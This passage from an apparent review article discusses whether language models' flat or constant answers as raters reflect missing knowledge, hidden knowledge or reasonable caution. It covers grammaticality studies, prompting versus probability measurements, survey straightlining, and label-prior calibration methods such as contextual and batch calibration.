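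Eighty native English speakers, ten for each phenomenon, also judged each of the same sentences ten times. On grammatical sentences, their accuracy did not differ significantly from the models'. On ungrammatical ones, they were far more accurate, and their answers became steadier and more accurate with repetition, unlike the models'. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to grammatical violations and should not yet be treated as theories of human language.

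### Minimal pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same material. They argue that the question tests both whether a model has learned the grammar and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. To test only the first, they compared the probabilities that models assign to sentences.

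A language model gives a probability to any sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Suppose, to invent some numbers, that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" 0.001, and that "studied" has a probability of 0.002 after either. Then the ratio between the two sentences is:

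> (0.02 × 0.002) / (0.001 × 0.002) = 20

Both sentences open with "Every child", so those words cancel out of the comparison. The grammatical sentence is 20 times as probable as the other, so the model gets this pair right. It doesn't matter if both sentences are extremely improbable, as almost any particular sentence is, because only their relative probability counts. The method involves no question, so the model cannot answer "yes" to both sentences.

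Hu and colleagues wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences and checked whether the models gave the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability. On this measure, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near the maximum on every phenomenon except center embedding, where the human participants had also done slightly worse than chance, at 47.1%. The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people tended to accept it (absolute correlations of 0.74 for davinci2 and 0.67 for davinci3). When asked, davinci3 called most of the ungrammatical sentences grammatical, yet it nearly always gave them a lower probability than their grammatical partners.

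Hu and colleagues also questioned the comparison with humans. Dentella and colleagues had counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that kind. People had also chosen between two keys, while the models could write anything. When Hu and colleagues gave models the prompt people had seen, with C for correct and N for not correct, the bias towards "yes" disappeared for davinci3 but not for davinci2. Both models remained close to chance, so the bias can't have been davinci3's only problem. Two models that Dentella and colleagues had not tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, outscored the human participants on the original answer key, although the sentences were already online and may have been in their training data.

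A language model's preference for "yes" or "no" can change with the set of questions. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, asked 16 open-weight models questions about everyday knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Half the correct answers were "yes". Without examples in the prompt, all four families of models leaned towards "yes" on one set of questions, but three of the four leaned towards "no" on another. Instruction-tuned models leaned less, on average, than the models they were built from. Correcting for the bias usually raised accuracy a little, which suggests that the bias had masked some of the models' knowledge.

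### Probability is not grammaticality

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that Hu and colleagues held people and models to different standards. People judged one sentence at a time and had to commit to an answer, while the models got credit for comparing two nearly identical sentences and never had to reject either. If probability measured grammaticality, most grammatical sentences should fall above some cut-off and most ungrammatical ones below it. The best cut-off sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, hardly better than the models' stated answers.

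Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer that a cut-off should be expected to fail, because a sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on whether it is grammatical:

> P(sentence) = sum over messages and grammaticality of P(sentence | message, grammaticality) × P(grammaticality | message) × P(message)

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge" because people talk about one moon more often than about several. The two sentences in a well-made minimal pair convey nearly the same message, so the message has little effect on which is more probable.

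The researchers tested this on large collections of sentences. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of English pairs. With all the sentences mixed together, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjusting for length and word frequency. Chance is 50% on both measures. Pairing helps, as the theory predicts, but 80% is well below the near-perfect scores on the original 80 sentences, so those scores don't show that the models had mastered English grammar in general.

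*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent attempt to separate grammaticality from other reasons for a low probability. The researchers started with 50 ordinary sentences, such as one in which John craves a glass of cold water. They changed the ending to make it ungrammatical ("water cold"), odd in practice ("cold tears") or close to nonsense ("cold laptops"). If probability tracked grammar in particular, endings like "water cold" should lower it most. In all eight models, however, endings like "cold laptops" lowered it more. Endings like "cold tears" lowered it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth.

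These results show that ungrammaticality can't be inferred from a low probability. They are weaker evidence against comparing minimal pairs, because "cold laptops" changes the message, and a theory in which probability reflects both message and grammar predicts a lower probability for an unlikely message as well as for an ungrammatical phrase. "Water cold" has the same words as "cold water" and nearly the same meaning, and it was substantially less probable in every model. Leivada and colleagues accept that models separate well-formed from ill-formed text to a good degree. They doubt that the difference in probability reflects a rule of grammar, since the words might just rarely appear in that order in the training data.

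### When asking works worse, and when it works better

The gap between the two methods appears in more than one set of sentences. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the methods on four tasks with six models, three from OpenAI and three small ones from Google. The simplest task was to predict the last word of a sentence. A researcher can give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and measure the probability of "are" as the next word, or quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

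Hu and Levy found that measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave better accuracy than asking it questions, though a few models did about as well when asked which of two words was the more plausible ending. The correlation between the direct measurements and the prompted answers fell as the task and wording moved further from plain prediction. Asking the models to compare two sentences worked better than asking about each one alone. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) repeats the comparison on material that includes Dentella and colleagues' sentences, and argues that the extra demands of a question hide more of what smaller models can do than of what larger ones can.

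In larger models, the answers can be more accurate than the probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open-weight models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, and models of 70 billion or more did better when asked. All of them beat chance by both methods, but the sentence a model gave the higher probability was often not the one it chose when asked, with a kappa of about 0.25. That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when both methods are right about most pairs.

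Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers are reports of its own probabilities. If they are, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. They conclude that the knowledge behind the answers is real but distinct from the knowledge behind the probabilities. This complicates the idea that a model's probabilities contain what it knows and its answers report those probabilities badly.

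The way of asking matters as well. Ide, Nishida and colleagues, in *How to Make the Most of LLMs’ Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared nine methods on English and Chinese minimal pairs. One of the best was to ask about each sentence separately and compare the probability of "Yes". If "Yes" had a probability of 0.95 for the grammatical sentence and 0.90 for its partner, the model would say "Yes" to both, but this method would count the pair as correct. Another was to put each sentence into a statement that it is grammatically acceptable, and compare the probabilities of the whole texts. The table gives accuracy on the English pairs for two models from Meta and Alibaba, each with its instruction-tuned version:

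| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-3 Instruct | Qwen2 | Qwen2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each sentence | 79.6% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Probability within a statement | 84.4% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Answering "A" or "B" | 77.4% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Probability of "Yes" for each sentence | 73.6% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The majority vote of 20 crowd workers was right on 88.6% of the pairs. Asking for a "Yes" gave the second-worst of all nine results for the original Llama-3 and the best for the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning raised that score by 15 points but slightly lowered the score from sentence probabilities. If the tuning had taught Llama-3 much grammar, the sentence probabilities would probably have improved too. It more likely taught the model how to handle the question, which fits the view that the original model's answers understated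 what it knew.

Some failures remained with both of the best methods. In one group of pairs, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Average accuracy was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the others. Human accuracy fell less, from 89.7% to 83.1%. When a model does badly whichever method researchers use to get its answer, a lack of knowledge becomes a more plausible explanation than an unsuitable question.

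By 2026, newer models could do the task well simply by answering. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) asked five models which sentence was more acceptable in each of 1,184 pairs based on examples from a linguistics journal. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People chose the linguists' preferred sentence about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. Changing the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer as an ordinary participant instead of a linguist, made little difference. The models did worst on binding, the rules for which noun a word like "himself" can refer to.

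Liu and Reiter suggest that the high scores reflect a tendency to accept too much. But a forced choice can't show such a tendency, because the model must choose one sentence over the other. So the study doesn't show whether these models would still say "yes" too often if they saw one sentence at a time.

The two camps still disagree about single judgments. A follow-up paper, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), concludes that larger models do better but still do not understand language as well as people do. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines the related claim that models lag behind people in understanding simple statements, and argues that earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models.

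Grammar is a favorable case for finding hidden knowledge because training on text teaches a model which sentences people write. Rating tasks usually lack this advantage. The probability a model assigns to a student's essay depends on the essay's topic and vocabulary, and is a poor measure of how well the student supports a claim. Researchers may also be unable to get the probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed the option of looking up the probability of any chosen token in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

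### What each side counts as understanding

Both sides now agree that probability and grammaticality are different, and that models usually give ungrammatical sentences a lower probability than their well-formed versions. They disagree about what more a model would have to do to count as understanding grammar.

In Dentella and colleagues' view, someone who has learned a rule applies it wherever it holds. That person can recognize a violation in a single sentence without seeing a correct version, and will give the same verdict the next time. People can do this, and Dentella and colleagues wanted to know whether models have a human-like command of language. They also argue that if fluent writing counts as evidence that a model knows grammar, poor judgments should count as evidence that it doesn't. davinci3 failed by this standard, whatever its probabilities were. The standard also suits anyone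 who uses a model's labels as data, because a distinction that doesn't appear in the labels can't help the analysis.

Hu and her co-authors consider a model to have learned a rule if it gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, other things being equal. Answering a question about whether a sentence is grammatical takes an additional skill. They point out in their 2026 paper that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" in training could know as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer. By this standard, davinci3 had learned much of the grammar that it got wrong when asked.

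The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. People who misread a complicated sentence can often correct themselves if they have more time. A language model computes its next-word probabilities the same way every time, so Katzir argues that extra time does not help it and that its mistakes show a lack of competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model can correct some of its mistakes, with the same parameters, if the prompt includes examples or the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Models that routinely reason this way have since become common, and extra time does help them.

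## The view that flat or unchanged answers can be reasonable

A competent rater may have good reason to give flat or unchanged answers, which the explanations so far treat as faults in what a model understands or in how it expresses what it knows. Someone given a nonsensical instruction may guess what the researcher wanted, and someone who can barely tell two essays apart has little reason to give them different marks.

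### People who receive irrelevant or misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick's experiment with misleading templates assumed, without testing it, that people would do much worse if the instruction was irrelevant or described the wrong task. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each one a sentence pair with one of 22 instructions, most of them lightly edited from the original experiment. Participants answered "Yes" or "No". Only the first answer counted, because later items might have revealed what the researchers were testing. They excluded 93 of the 597 participants for finishing the study in about half a minute or less.

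For the misleading instructions, they chose pairs on which the two tasks have opposite answers. In one pair, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the sentence that follows calls a female rabbit a buck. The correct answer is "Yes" if the task is to judge whether the passage and the sentence share many words, and "No" if it is to judge whether the sentence follows from the passage. Each answer therefore shows which task the participant was doing, unlike the accuracies in the original experiment.

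People did well with proper instructions. With misleading ones, they mostly did the task that the instruction described, so their answers disagreed with the key for the inference task. With irrelevant ones, they mostly did the inference task anyway, and their accuracy varied less from one irrelevant instruction to another than the models' did. The table shows how often answers matched the inference key under two of the instructions:

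| Instruction | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading: does the passage have the same meaning as the sentence? | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Irrelevant: a complaint about grammatical endings in Middle English | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |

GPT-4 resembles T0++ less than the first row suggests. Across all ten misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern than the other models did, though its results varied widely between instructions. Each model was tested on only five pairs per misleading instruction, so any single figure in that row could easily have been different.

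After the test item, every participant answered four control items, two with misleading instructions and two with proper instructions for the inference task. Of the 504 participants, 384 got both inference items right, and excluding the rest hardly changed the results, so an inability to do inference does not explain people's low scores under misleading instructions. Only 238 participants (47%) got both control items with misleading instructions right, and this group had also followed the misleading instructions much more strictly on the test item. People therefore had a strong tendency to follow the instructions, but far from all of them did so.

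People also do well after a remark about fish stock, which removes one part of the original argument: a model's success with such a prompt is no sign that it reads in a peculiarly inhuman way. The irrelevant templates kept the quotation marks and question mark around the second sentence, so people had the same hint about the task as the models. Webson and colleagues also point out that inference may be an unusually natural guess when someone sees two sentences and a "Yes" or "No" choice. A reader shown an irrelevant remark and then an essay would have much less idea what a score from 1 to 5 should mean.

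The claim about misleading instructions still holds for models given no examples. When the instruction called for a different task, people switched to it, while T0++ and Flan-T5 usually kept judging inference. GPT-3.5 also did this, but less often.

Many of the original results, however, came from models that had learned from labelled examples. A small pilot study suggests that people who get similar feedback also depart from a misleading instruction. Undergraduates judged 32 pairs of texts under one instruction each, and eight of the students were told after every answer whether it matched the answer key for inference. Without feedback, a student asked whether one text paraphrased the other followed that instruction. Another student, given the same instruction with feedback, soon worked out that the real task was inference. The question about grammar was harder to reconcile with the feedback,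 and of two students who were asked it, one eventually found the real task and the other remained confused.

T0++ answered a question about grammar as if it were about inference, and the most interesting comparison is with the students who judged grammar without feedback. Every sentence they saw was grammatical, so the right answer was always "Yes". After many identical answers, the students began to suspect that they had misunderstood the task, and some decided that "grammatically correct" must also cover whether the sentence fitted the passage. T0++ received each pair separately, so a run of identical answers cannot explain its behavior. In the main study, people who saw one pair tended to judge grammar when instructed to.

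### How far wording moves people and models

People also change their answers when only the wording changes. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same altered instructions to people and to five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. The alterations included synonyms, spelling errors, reordered labels, different labels and a request to be careful. Ten people answered each item under each instruction, while each model answered 100 times.

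Li and colleagues compared the answers under each altered instruction with those under the original one, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. The average was 0.33 for people and 0.22 for the models. Two groups of ten people will differ somewhat even if they read the same instruction, so the higher average does not show that people are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviations were 0.04 for people and 0.16 for models. People's answers shifted by about the same amount whatever the alteration, as one would expect if much of the shift was chance, whereas the models reacted strongly to some alterations and weakly to others.

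Some of the shifts in people's answers were too large to be chance. Reversing the order of the labels, changing the set of labels and asking for a confidence score all altered people's offensiveness ratings. Misspelled labels and the request to be careful altered their choice of emotion, though the request had much less effect on the models. Li and colleagues conclude that new labels affect people and models to a similar degree, but that spelling errors and label order affect models more. A researcher who requires a model's answers to stay the same whenever the wording changes is therefore setting a standard that human annotators don't meet.

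Researchers have long known which wordings sway people's answers to opinion surveys. For example, people tend to agree with a statement when a question invites them to. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families for five such effects. No model showed the human pattern on all five. The researchers also misspelled words or scrambled letters, which people largely ignore, and every model's answers changed significantly in at least some of these tests.

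The Llama 2 chat models, which were further trained on human feedback, were less swayed by leading wording than the versions without that training, which seems desirable in a rater. But they usually reacted more to spelling errors, so they were not steadier overall. People who are sure of their opinions are harder to sway, but Tjuatja and colleagues found no such link between certainty and resistance to wording in seven of the nine models. A firm opinion would be a good reason for an unchanged answer, but the evidence does not support that explanation for these models, all of which are now old.

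### Why a rater with little information should stay near the average

Flat scores have a different, statistical justification. Suppose that every essay has a true score, that a rater sees only some evidence about it, and that the goal is to minimize the average squared error of the ratings. Many essays with different true scores will look the same on that evidence, and the best rating for each is the average of their true scores.

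The variance of the true scores then splits into two parts:

> variance of true scores = variance of ratings + average variance of true scores among essays that look the same to the rater

The last term is what the rater cannot explain. If the rater can explain a share *s* of the true variance, then:

> variance of ratings = *s* × variance of true scores

Suppose the true scores for a set of essays average 3 on a five-point scale with a variance of 1, and the rater can explain a tenth of that variance. Its ratings should then have a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the scores follow a bell curve and the rater rounds to whole numbers, it will give a 3 to about 89% of the essays, although only 38% have a true score that rounds to 3.

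Spreading the scores out would make them less accurate. The table compares three raters' scores for these essays before rounding. The last two raters have the same information and rank the essays in the same order.

| Rater | Standard deviation of ratings | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every essay a 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gives its best estimate | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Stretches its estimates to match the true spread | 1.00 | 1.37 |

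The histogram of the stretched ratings is the closest to that of the true ratings, but giving every essay a 3 produces a smaller error. A rater that knows little should therefore give nearly constant scores.

If flat ratings are best estimates, their variance measures how much of the variation in true scores the rater could infer from the essays. In the example, that is only a tenth, so the ratings correlate with the true scores at only √0.1, or 0.32. The rater has made no mistake in using its information, but the ratings give very little help to a researcher who needs to tell good essays from bad ones.

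Two checks can show whether a given rater's flatness has this justification. First, essays that receive a best estimate of 3.5 should have true scores that average 3.5. If they average 4 instead, while those rated 2.5 average 2, the rater's estimates are flatter than its information justifies. Second, the standard deviation of the best estimates, divided by that of the human scores, should equal the correlation between the estimates and the scores. This rule holds even when the human scores contain random noise, because a rater cannot predict noise.

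The essay judge Jev's scores had a slope of 0.37 on the human scores and a rank correlation of 0.48 with them. If the ordinary correlation was about the same, Jev's scores had 0.37 / 0.48 = 77% of the human spread. The best estimates of the human scores from the same information would have had only 48%, so Jev's scores were more spread out than its information justified, even though they were less spread out than the human scores.

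Human scores may be a poor standard for spread because people tend to make predictions that are too extreme for the evidence they have. Kahneman and Tversky write in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* that people often predict whatever outcome best matches their impression of a case, with little regard for how accurate such predictions are. When people predicted students' grades from three kinds of evidence, their predictions were about equally extreme whether the evidence was strong or weak. If a model's scores vary less than a human's, the narrower spread may therefore be justified.

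One limit of this argument is that the rater needs an accurate estimate of the average. A model that receives one essay per prompt has no information about the other essays, so it can only move its score toward an average based on its training or the instruction. If the essays are unusually good, its scores will be both too flat and too low.

The formula also concerns ratings on a fine scale. With labels, a rater can have a lot of information and still be right to give the same answer every time. Suppose a model estimates that some comments have a 1% chance of being hateful and others a 40% chance. To get as many labels right as possible, it should answer "no" for all of them, since "no" is always the more likely answer. A constant label therefore does not show that the model extracted little information from the comments, whereas a constant best estimate would.

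Whether flat answers are reasonable also depends on what the answers are for. Song and Hong's study of digital skills aimed for a realistic set of answers, in which some people cannot do any of the tasks. Middling answers would have been sensible guesses for the study's personas, but a set of best guesses will always vary less than the people it describes.

### Items that are alike or have several defensible answers

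Sometimes scores hardly vary because the items hardly differ. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it often happens when the items have already been selected, as when a rater marks only the finalists in an essay competition. The spread of a careful rater's scores should then shrink even more than the spread of the true scores.

To see why, suppose that the rater's impression of each essay equals the true score plus random error with a variance of 1, and that both the scores and the errors follow bell curves. The impression can then explain a share V / (V + 1) of the variance in true scores, where V is that variance.

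| | All essays | Finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true scores | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Share the rater can explain | 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% | 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20% |
| Standard deviation of best estimates | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The finalists are half as spread out as the full set, but their ratings are less than a third as spread out, even though the rater is no less perceptive than before. A narrow range of items cannot explain GPT-5's compressed scores for clock drawings, because the drawings covered the whole scale.

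In other cases the items differ, but more than one answer is right. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on who is speaking to whom, and the instruction may not resolve this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of collecting ratings. Under forced choice, a rater has to pick one answer, while with a response set, the rater marks every reasonable answer, which may be both "yes" and "no".

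Forced choice can make two raters look very different when they agree completely about what is reasonable. Suppose that both consider 10 out of 100 comments clearly toxic, 40 clearly harmless and 50 open to either answer. The number of comments that a rater labels toxic is then:

> 10 + 50 × probability of choosing "yes" when both answers are reasonable

Suppose that out of 100 comments, 10 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly not, and 50 are unclear. A person who answers "yes" for half of the unclear comments labels 35 comments toxic. A model that answers "no" for all of them labels only 10 toxic, so 90% of its answers are the same. The model's labels then reflect how it handles unclear cases more than how it judges the comments.

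Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of comments. The usual way to choose a judge is to reduce the human ratings of each item to one correct label and pick the model that agrees with those labels most often. This method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for several reasonable answers. A researcher who suspects that a model answers "no" whenever in doubt can ask it for all reasonable answers, or add a "maybe" option with a clear rule for when to use it. If the model still gives only one answer for nearly every comment, ambiguity does not justify its answers.

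### How survey researchers look for inattentive respondents

Survey researchers face a similar problem with people, some of whom click the same answer all the way down a page to finish quickly. This is usually called straightlining. Researchers often count the longest run of identical answers and remove respondents whose run is too long. They can also reverse the wording of some questions, because a person who strongly agrees both that life is going well and that it is going badly has probably not read them.

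A long run can also come from someone who answers carefully. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, simulated people who answer five questions about satisfaction with life, all worded in the same direction, with six possible answers. Every simulated person answered honestly, with some random error, yet some of them gave the same answer five times:

| Simulated questionnaire | Respondents with five identical answers |
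|---|---|
| Settings chosen to resemble a real survey | 7.3% |
| Less random error in the answers | 11.4% |
| Questions more closely tied to satisfaction | 11.0% |
| Both improvements | 16.3% |
| Original settings, one question reversed | 0.1% |

In Reuning and Plutzer's simulations, better questions produced more identical answers, because five good measures of the same thing ought to agree. In the real survey, 16.4% of respondents gave identical answers, almost the same as in the best simulated questionnaire. Reuning and Plutzer therefore warn that deleting such respondents might remove mainly careful ones. The match does not establish this, because the settings they chose to resemble the survey produced only 7.3%, and the other real cases could well have been careless.

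In the simulations, deleting careful respondents reduced the estimated effect of discrimination on life satisfaction by 13% to 24%, because the people removed were mostly those with the strongest feelings.

One reversed question eliminated 98% of the honest straightlining, but reversal does not help when people's true answers are in the middle. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, about 4% of the simulated respondents chose the middle answer every time, whether or not some questions were reversed, because the opposite of a 3 is still a 3. Questions about how often something happens are also hard to reverse without confusing people, and most people who have never gone hungry will truthfully answer "never" to every such question about hunger.

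The test also misses careless people who vary their answers. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, showed Swiss conscripts a five-minute video of an actor and had them rate his personality on 60 statements. They told some to answer carefully and others to finish as fast as possible without getting caught. When the statements included reversed wordings, the longest run of identical answers made a randomly chosen careless respondent look more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one 64% of the time, where 50% is chance. This measure did no better than chance when all the statements about a trait pointed the same way, or when respondents became careless only in the last third.

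Checks for consistency worked much better. One splits the statements about each trait into two halves and tests whether a person's scores on the two halves correlate. It achieved 88% with the reversed wordings and 84% without them. The instruction to avoid getting caught probably made long runs rarer than in ordinary surveys. *More than just noise* (2026) identified respondents as careless if they failed to follow an explicit instruction to choose a certain answer. The careless respondents' longest runs averaged 15 answers, compared with 9 for attentive respondents. But run lengths in the careless group varied so much that many individuals would have been hard to classify.

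A reversed question can also give a false alarm. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes respondents who form an expectation from the instructions or the first few questions, then answer according to it and miss a later "not". They have understood the subject of the questionnaire but misread one sentence. The small models that kept answering the familiar question when told to do the opposite may have made a similar error.

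For a model that gives every essay a 4 for how well it supports its claim, the reversed question would ask how poorly each essay supports its claim. If all the scores stay at 4, the model is ignoring the direction of the question. If they all become 2, the model has responded to the change, but it could have produced both sets of scores by assuming that every essay is fairly good. The consistency checks suggest a better way to test whether the scores depend on the essays, which is to see whether the few that get an unusual score under one wording also get one under another.

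## Whether information about the items survives beneath a constant answer

Suppose a model labels every film review in a set "positive", although half are negative. The three views have different implications for the probabilities behind those answers. If the model has not understood the task, its probability for "positive" should be unrelated to how favorable a review is. If it has information that its answers don't show, that probability should be lower for the negative reviews, even if it never drops below 50%. This pattern is also consistent with the view that flat answers can be reasonable, provided there was good reason to expect mostly positive reviews.

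### How a label prior hides the items

Researchers usually compare two labels by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's. The log-odds of "positive" are 0 when both labels are equally likely, and above 0 when "positive" is more likely. To a first approximation, they are a sum:

> log-odds of "positive" = label prior + evidence from the item

The label prior is the same for every item that follows the same instruction and examples. If the prior log-odds of "positive" are 3, the model answers "negative" only when the review contributes less than −3. A mildly unfavorable review that contributes −1 leaves log-odds of 2, so the model still answers "positive", with a probability of 88%.

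The table shows two made-up models that label the same four reviews. The log-odds average 3.1 for both models, and the "centered" columns show the log-odds minus that average.

| Correct label | Model A, log-odds | Model A, centered | Model B, log-odds | Model B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2.1 | −1.0 | 3.4 | +0.3 |
| Negative | 2.9 | −0.2 | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Positive | 3.4 | +0.3 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
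| Positive | 4.0 | +0.9 | 4.0 | +0.9 |

Both models answer "positive" four times, with probabilities between 89% and 98%. After centering, both answer "positive" twice and "negative" twice, but Model A gets all four reviews right, while Model B gets only two, the number expected from guessing. The rise in accuracy is evidence that a model had information about the reviews. The even split is not, because centering splits almost any set of numbers. A proper test needs many more reviews, since random numbers would sort these four correctly one time in six.

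A label prior can also be justified. If 95% of the reviews in a set are positive, the log-odds that a review is positive, before reading it, should be ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. Removing that prior would make the labels worse.

### Contextual and batch calibration

The best-known method for removing a label prior comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which found that reordering four solved examples could move a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%. The model was biased toward labels frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt and words common in its training text. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it labeled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. These biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt that biased the model toward "positive", raising the cut-off for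 that label from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

Finding the best cut-off normally takes labeled data. Contextual calibration instead estimates it by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the usual examples. In one such prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" expresses no sentiment. The method then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the input with no content. A review with a 60% probability of "positive" gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so its label changes to "negative". Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs with no content. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

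But an empty item is not always neutral. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, point out that if the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the two match perfectly. The model then leans towards "yes" because they match, not because of its label prior. On a task of this kind, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81% to 57%.

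Batch calibration uses real items instead:

1. Run the model on a batch of unlabeled items and record the log-probability of each label.
2. Average these values over the batch, separately for each label.
3. Subtract each label's average from its value for every item.
4. Give each item the label with the highest remaining value.

With two labels, this amounts to subtracting the average log-odds, as in the table above. About ten items were enough for good results. Over 13 tasks, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66% to 74%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62%.

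More recent tests show smaller gains for models that follow instructions well. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, applied both methods to Llama 3.1 8B. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, batch calibration raised the original model's accuracy from 59% to 85.5%, but the instruction-tuned version's only from 86.6% to 88.7%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, batch calibration made almost no difference, and contextual calibration lowered the original model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points. They also tried reusing a correction with a different prompt or a related model, and it kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. A label prior is evidently specific to the combination of model, prompt and material, so researchers can't measure it once and apply it everywhere.

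Batch calibration also works badly when one class is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 news reports describe protests, and that the log-odds of "protest" are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 for the protest reports and −4 for the others.

| Cut-off for "protest" | Protests found | Other reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the model's own answer | 8 | 0 |
| −3.85, the average over the batch | 50 | 418 |
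| −2.5, halfway between the two groups | 47 | 63 |

The model's answers are nearly constant, and batch calibration replaces them with hundreds of false alarms, but the log-odds contain the same information in every row. A researcher can check whether that information exists without choosing a cut-off, by measuring how often a randomly chosen report of a protest has higher log-odds than a randomly chosen report of something else. Here, the protest report has higher log-odds 98% of the time.

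Similar corrections exist for other kinds of task. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer questionnaires as invented people and drift towards kinder answers than those people would give. The researchers ask each question again under a neutral persona and use the result to remove the model's default answer. This reduced the bias without retraining, though the correction overshoots if it is too strong.

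### Label collapse in five models

Calibration can also be used for diagnosis. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, includes both methods to check whether label priors explain extremely unbalanced predictions. The most detailed study of this kind is Guo and Yuan's *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses "label collapse" to mean that a model gives the same label whatever the item is.

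They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 write in the usual way, one token at a time. The other three, two versions of LLaDA and the separately trained iLLaDA, are diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several passes. The prompts contained solved examples, usually between 4 and 30, split equally or nearly equally between the two labels. They tested each combination of model, labels and examples on 200 items, either sentences from film reviews or statements to classify as safe or unsafe.

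They tried 20 pairs of label words, including "positive" and "negative", "circle" and "square", and "rich" and "poor". For ten of the pairs, they changed only the labels in the film-review examples, so the model had to infer from the examples which word stood for a good review.

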